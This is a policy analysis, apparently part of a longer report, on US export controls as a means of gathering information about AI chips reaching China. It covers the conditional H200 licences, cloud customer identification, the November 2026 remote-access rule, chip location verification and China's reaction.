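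A US counterterrorism official told the Post that the closure had reduced the intelligence the US collected, damaged relations with friendly spy agencies and sent the extremists to other sites. The Post relied heavily on anonymous officials, and no public evidence shows how many attacks the closure prevented. A commander whose troops were in danger might reasonably have accepted the loss of intelligence. In the earlier model's terms, the military cared mostly about b, the harm the enemy could do with the resource, and the CIA about k, the harm from knowing less.

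A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money will often want to close the account, but closing it ends the record of payments and may warn the customer. US law enforcement agencies can therefore send the bank a "keep open" request. Under 2007 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, the bank should get a written request that states its purpose and lasts no more than six months, though the agency can renew it. The bank makes the final decision. Since 2021 federal law has stopped regulators from penalising a bank merely for complying, though the bank must still report suspicious transactions.

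Leaving a bank account open to monitor it is easier to justify than selling chips to a rival, because the monitoring has a time limit. Investigators can watch an account for six months and then have the bank close it. A chip keeps working for years after the sale, and the seller usually can't take it back, so the information gained has to be worth letting the rival use the chip for as long as it works.

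Export licensing has also given governments information. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that spies can't read them. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a committee of the US National Research Council, identified two main purposes of these controls, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. A company that wanted to export a product had to show officials in detail what it could do. The committee recommended looser controls but wanted exporters to keep giving the government full technical specifications.

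The committee also warned that the controls could encourage foreign competitors. These companies would have had no reason to explain their products to the US government when selling to foreign customers, so controls strict enough to create many of them would eventually have reduced what the government learned from licensing. When the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, it still collected much of the information by keeping a technical review for many products and requiring reports on some sales. This decision was easier than the one about chips because anyone can copy software and the restrictions were already failing.

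### Selling the H200 with conditions

The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip goes furthest in making sales conditional on information. Before it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any application to sell such chips to China. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000.

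BIS expected the conditions to provide "additional transparency on the commodities being exported", so collecting information was a stated aim of the rule. An applicant must tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States. China and Macau together can receive no more than half as much computing power from a given chip model as American customers have received. The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or owned by companies based there.

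Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from it, which stops the exporter from sending a better chip than it declared. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries. Every licensed chip therefore passes through American customs, where officials get a second count.

This is much more than an invoice would show, but it goes to BIS and the agencies that review licences with it. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outside analysts still have to estimate the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue, while officials may have the exact figure.

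BIS gets a good initial count, but its information is weakest after delivery, and it lacks what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The exporter learns about remote users from the Chinese buyer, who may leave some out or sign up new ones later. The required certifications cover the situation when the exporter applies and ships. They don't commit it to regular reports afterwards, though BIS can attach conditions to an individual licence. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant details by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it probably can't do this often inside China, because it has few officers in the region and China limits what they can investigate.

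The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that the paperwork amounts to 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work, or 17 minutes per application. That can't include the time it takes to collect customer lists in China and run laboratory tests. Even so, the main drawback for the United States is that China gets the chips.

Supporters of limited sales can argue that a Chinese company that buys a licensed H200 may not need a smuggled chip, so licensed sales would replace some chips that officials count poorly with chips they can count well. Opponents can reply that most of the licensed chips would add to China's supply rather than replace smuggled ones, and that the chips are worth far more to China than the information is to the United States. In principle, 100,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in little more than a day.

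Which side is right depends largely on how many smuggled chips the licensed ones replace. Suppose ChinaTalk's count of China's chips had included another 100,000 licensed H200s, and that the error in the smuggling estimate shrinks in proportion to smuggling. Using the standard deviations given earlier for each channel, the results would be:

| Share of licensed chips that replace smuggled ones | Change in China's total, in H100e | Change in standard deviation | Change in worst case (total plus two standard deviations) |
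|---|---|---|---|
| None | +100,000 | 0 | +100,000 |
| Half | +50,000 | −25,000 | About 0 |
| All | 0 | −47,000 | −94,000 |

A planner who prepares for the worst case would break even if about half of the licensed chips replaced smuggled ones. That share seems optimistic, because legal H20s didn't stop smuggling in 2024 and smugglers have since moved on to Blackwells, which are more powerful than the H200. The H200 would probably replace more smuggled chips than the H20 did, since it is a closer substitute for them. Still, the information alone is a weak reason to sell it, and supporters of the sales mostly rely on other reasons, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

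### Identifying cloud customers

A company that rents out chips can see more about how they are used than a company that sells them. It knows how many chips each customer is using and for how long, because it has to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that the provider can often tell training from inference by the pattern of use, without reading the customer's data. It proposes that governments use cloud companies as record keepers, much as they use banks.

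In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal three years later. Companies would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would keep most of these records themselves and certify to the department every year that their checks were adequate.

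The proposal also called for a direct report to the government whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

A threshold that high would have revealed very little about China. By Cunningham's estimates, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about a tenth of that many operations and Moonshot's Kimi K3 took less than a quarter. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered K3 and perhaps LongCat, but as computing got cheaper it would also have covered many ordinary foreign customers. A threshold based on the number of chips a customer rents would be easier to apply, because a cloud company can count chips without estimating anything.

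Customers can evade identity checks by renting through a shell company or a reseller, or by choosing a cloud company outside American jurisdiction. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported show how easily Chinese developers can disguise small customers. Disguising a large customer should be harder. At $2 per chip-hour, a plausible price for an H100, renting 10,000 of them for a year costs about $175 million. A cloud company would normally want to know who was paying that much, though some might choose not to check.

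Cloud companies would pay for the checks, and some foreign customers would object to an American company collecting their details for possible government use. If those customers moved to foreign competitors, the government would lose records it could otherwise subpoena. Customers with something to hide would be the most likely to leave, and theirs are the records the government most wants to see.

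### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For most of the time the chip controls have been in force, Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they couldn't buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules didn't cover computing power supplied over a network. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use under export controls, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

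The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.

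Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of TPP. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 Blackwells would be enough to reach the same total. At the power allowance used earlier for servers and networking, 760 H100s need a little under one megawatt, far too little to spot in a satellite photograph. By DeepSeek's figures, that many H100s could still have trained V3 in about five months, although a run the size of LongCat 2.0 would have taken more than a year.

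A cloud company might try to stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several sites. The limit applies to the total for "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Unlinked sites would be hard to use together for one large training run, though each could still serve users. Supplying all the computing that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 1,360 separate data centres, each just below the limit. Splitting could therefore hide small developers but not most of the market.

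The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of smuggling is unusually high. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if reports are filed, but sources differ on who files them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American companies do so every month. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The difference could matter a good deal, because a chipmaker can report where it sent the chips, but only the cloud company knows who is renting them.

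The exemption doesn't appear to cover the licence for serving Chinese customers, which applies to overseas data centres wherever they are and whoever owns them. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, the most important one in ChinaTalk's estimate, would therefore need a licence unless another exception applied. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, and this might cover the cluster because ByteDance runs one of the world's largest for TikTok. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the computing must be used exclusively for this purpose and reported. But the same chips could train a chatbot overnight, and BIS would probably have to rely on the data centre to notice.

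### Whether the rule will reveal remote use or move it

The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to stop circumvention, and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions no aim of collecting information. But the rule could still produce a lot of it. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. An operator that applies will presumably have to name its Chinese customers and describe how much computing they use, details that the big American cloud companies declined to give ChinaTalk.

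Operators will decide whether to apply based on what they expect BIS to do. BIS has promised to review applications case by case but has not said how strict it will be. If it approves many applications with reporting conditions, it could end up with a fairly complete list. If it refuses nearly all of them, operators will learn that applying draws attention without getting them a licence, and those willing to break the rule will stop applying.

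Some operators also have a reason not to disclose past deployments. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies. An operator that disclosed such a deployment in an application might be giving BIS evidence against itself. BIS would probably have learned more if it had offered an amnesty to operators that came forward during the 90 days.

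The rule could reduce visibility even if most operators cooperate. Remote access accounts for nearly half of the variance in ChinaTalk's total, so exact figures for it would make the total much more certain. But if Chinese companies replaced some of their rented chips with smuggled ones, the less reliable smuggling estimate would have to cover more chips. On the same assumptions as before, the improvement would disappear once companies had replaced about 200,000 H100e, roughly a fifth of the remote total, even if BIS knew everything about the rest.

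It is unclear whether that much would move. Chinese companies that lose rented chips could also use Chinese ones, but Huawei can't yet make enough even for its existing customers. They could buy weaker chips that US rules allow, and those purchases would leave invoices. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese tenants could look for other customers or sell its servers to a smuggler, and it would have more reason to sell if demand elsewhere was weak. BIS would have some protection against such sales because the rule covers re-exports and Malaysia has its own controls.

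Malaysia's experience suggests that such records help less than they should. Since July 2025, the country has required companies to have a permit to export American AI chips or move them through its territory. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry was still checking whether a company called Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported the chips it brought in. A permit system shows only the exports that companies have declared, so officials have to look for the chips to find undeclared ones.

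Chinese companies might also rent chips inside the United States. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a data centre in Texas whose chips never left the country. Moving there would resemble Germany's switch from its own telegraph cables to lines that ran through Britain. American cloud companies would hold the records, and the US government could demand those records or cut off the customer. Chinese companies know this, which limits how much work they would move.

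The burden falls mostly on companies outside China. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories have to find out whether their customers have Chinese owners, and companies in the five countries face delays even if they have no Chinese customers. EconoTimes reports that Singapore's government was discussing the rule with American officials and looking for ways to preserve access for legitimate businesses. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. Those threats may secure cooperation for now, because these countries have few other sources of advanced chips, but they also give governments a reason to look for alternatives, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

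### Checking where a chip is

Licences and customer lists depend on people telling the truth. Location verification would have the chip itself provide evidence of where it is. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne propose doing this by timing messages. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

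maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore checks a chip in Johor, just across the water, and gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

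A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip isn't in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network congestion can also cause it. A smuggler can't leave a decoy computer in Johor to answer instead, because the decoy would need the chip's secret key. Extracting a key from modern hardware is difficult, though a government laboratory might manage it.

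Disconnecting the chip would be much easier. A smuggled chip would then stop replying, and officials would have to work out why. Suppose the region has a million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and repairs or network faults stop 2% of the legitimate ones from replying in any month. About 30,000 chips would fail to reply, about a third of them smuggled. A missing reply wouldn't prove any owner guilty, but inspectors who visited the sites of these chips would find a smuggled one missing far more often than the 1% of the time they would if they chose chips at random.

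The number of chips that don't respond to location checks would also give analysts a rough upper limit on smuggling, so they would depend less on guessing what share of it is detected. But the count would cover only chips with the feature, so it would miss the many smuggled chips already in China. Location checks also wouldn't detect remote access, because a chip in Johor would pass whether its user was in Singapore or Beijing.

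Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a version of this, software that could show which country a chip was operating in, partly by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It was to be available first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to monitor the condition of their chips. Customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would choose not to. The results go to the customer and Nvidia, so BIS would see them only if either one shared them.

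The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a similar bill in the House, was meant to make such checks compulsory. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. BIS could have included a similar requirement in its November rule, but its summary of the changes lists none.

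The technical costs would probably be modest, since the method needs some software, a few servers in each region and occasional messages. Customers might object more to the connection itself. Many operators isolate sensitive machines from the internet, and their security staff would normally try to remove a feature that reports to a foreign company. A compulsory feature would also have to resist being disabled, which makes it harder to convince buyers that it does nothing besides reporting.

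### Beijing's response

China objected to tracking before any rule required it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that the US government would let it resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or "kill switches".

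Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might send to China. The trackers were separate devices, so they don't show that the H20 itself had a tracking function, but the report probably made Nvidia's denials less convincing in Beijing.

Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials discouraged companies that August from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The H20 had once given outsiders their best evidence about Chinese purchases. By the autumn it was still legal to sell with a licence, but hardly anyone was buying it.

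Fear of tracking was only one of several possible reasons, any of which could have been enough. China wanted its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and a security warning is a convenient way to make them do so. The Financial Times also reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had offended Chinese leaders by talking of selling China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

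Beijing had better grounds for concern about monitoring with the H200, because its buyers have to describe their security and identify their customers to the US government. In January 2026, soon after Washington published these conditions, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been turning the chips away. Beijing later let some in, which suggests that it found the conditions tolerable, but it kept the numbers low.

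Chinese companies' large orders for Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards could help separate these motives if Beijing approves the orders. Nvidia could hide a tracker in these cards just as easily, so a government that mainly feared sabotage would presumably block them too. The cards also compete less directly with Huawei's best chips and aren't subject to the H200's conditions. Approval would count against the claim about secret tracking, but it wouldn't show whether Beijing cared more about protecting Huawei or about keeping Chinese customer lists away from Washington.

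Going by Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections, the second worry seems at least reasonable, since a list of remote users and a description of a site's defences would help anyone planning a cyberattack on Chinese AI companies. Washington would probably lose fewer buyers in China if it asked for little more than chip counts. It can ask for more from cloud companies in Malaysia and Singapore, which depend on American chips and whose governments aren't trying to stop them from buying them.
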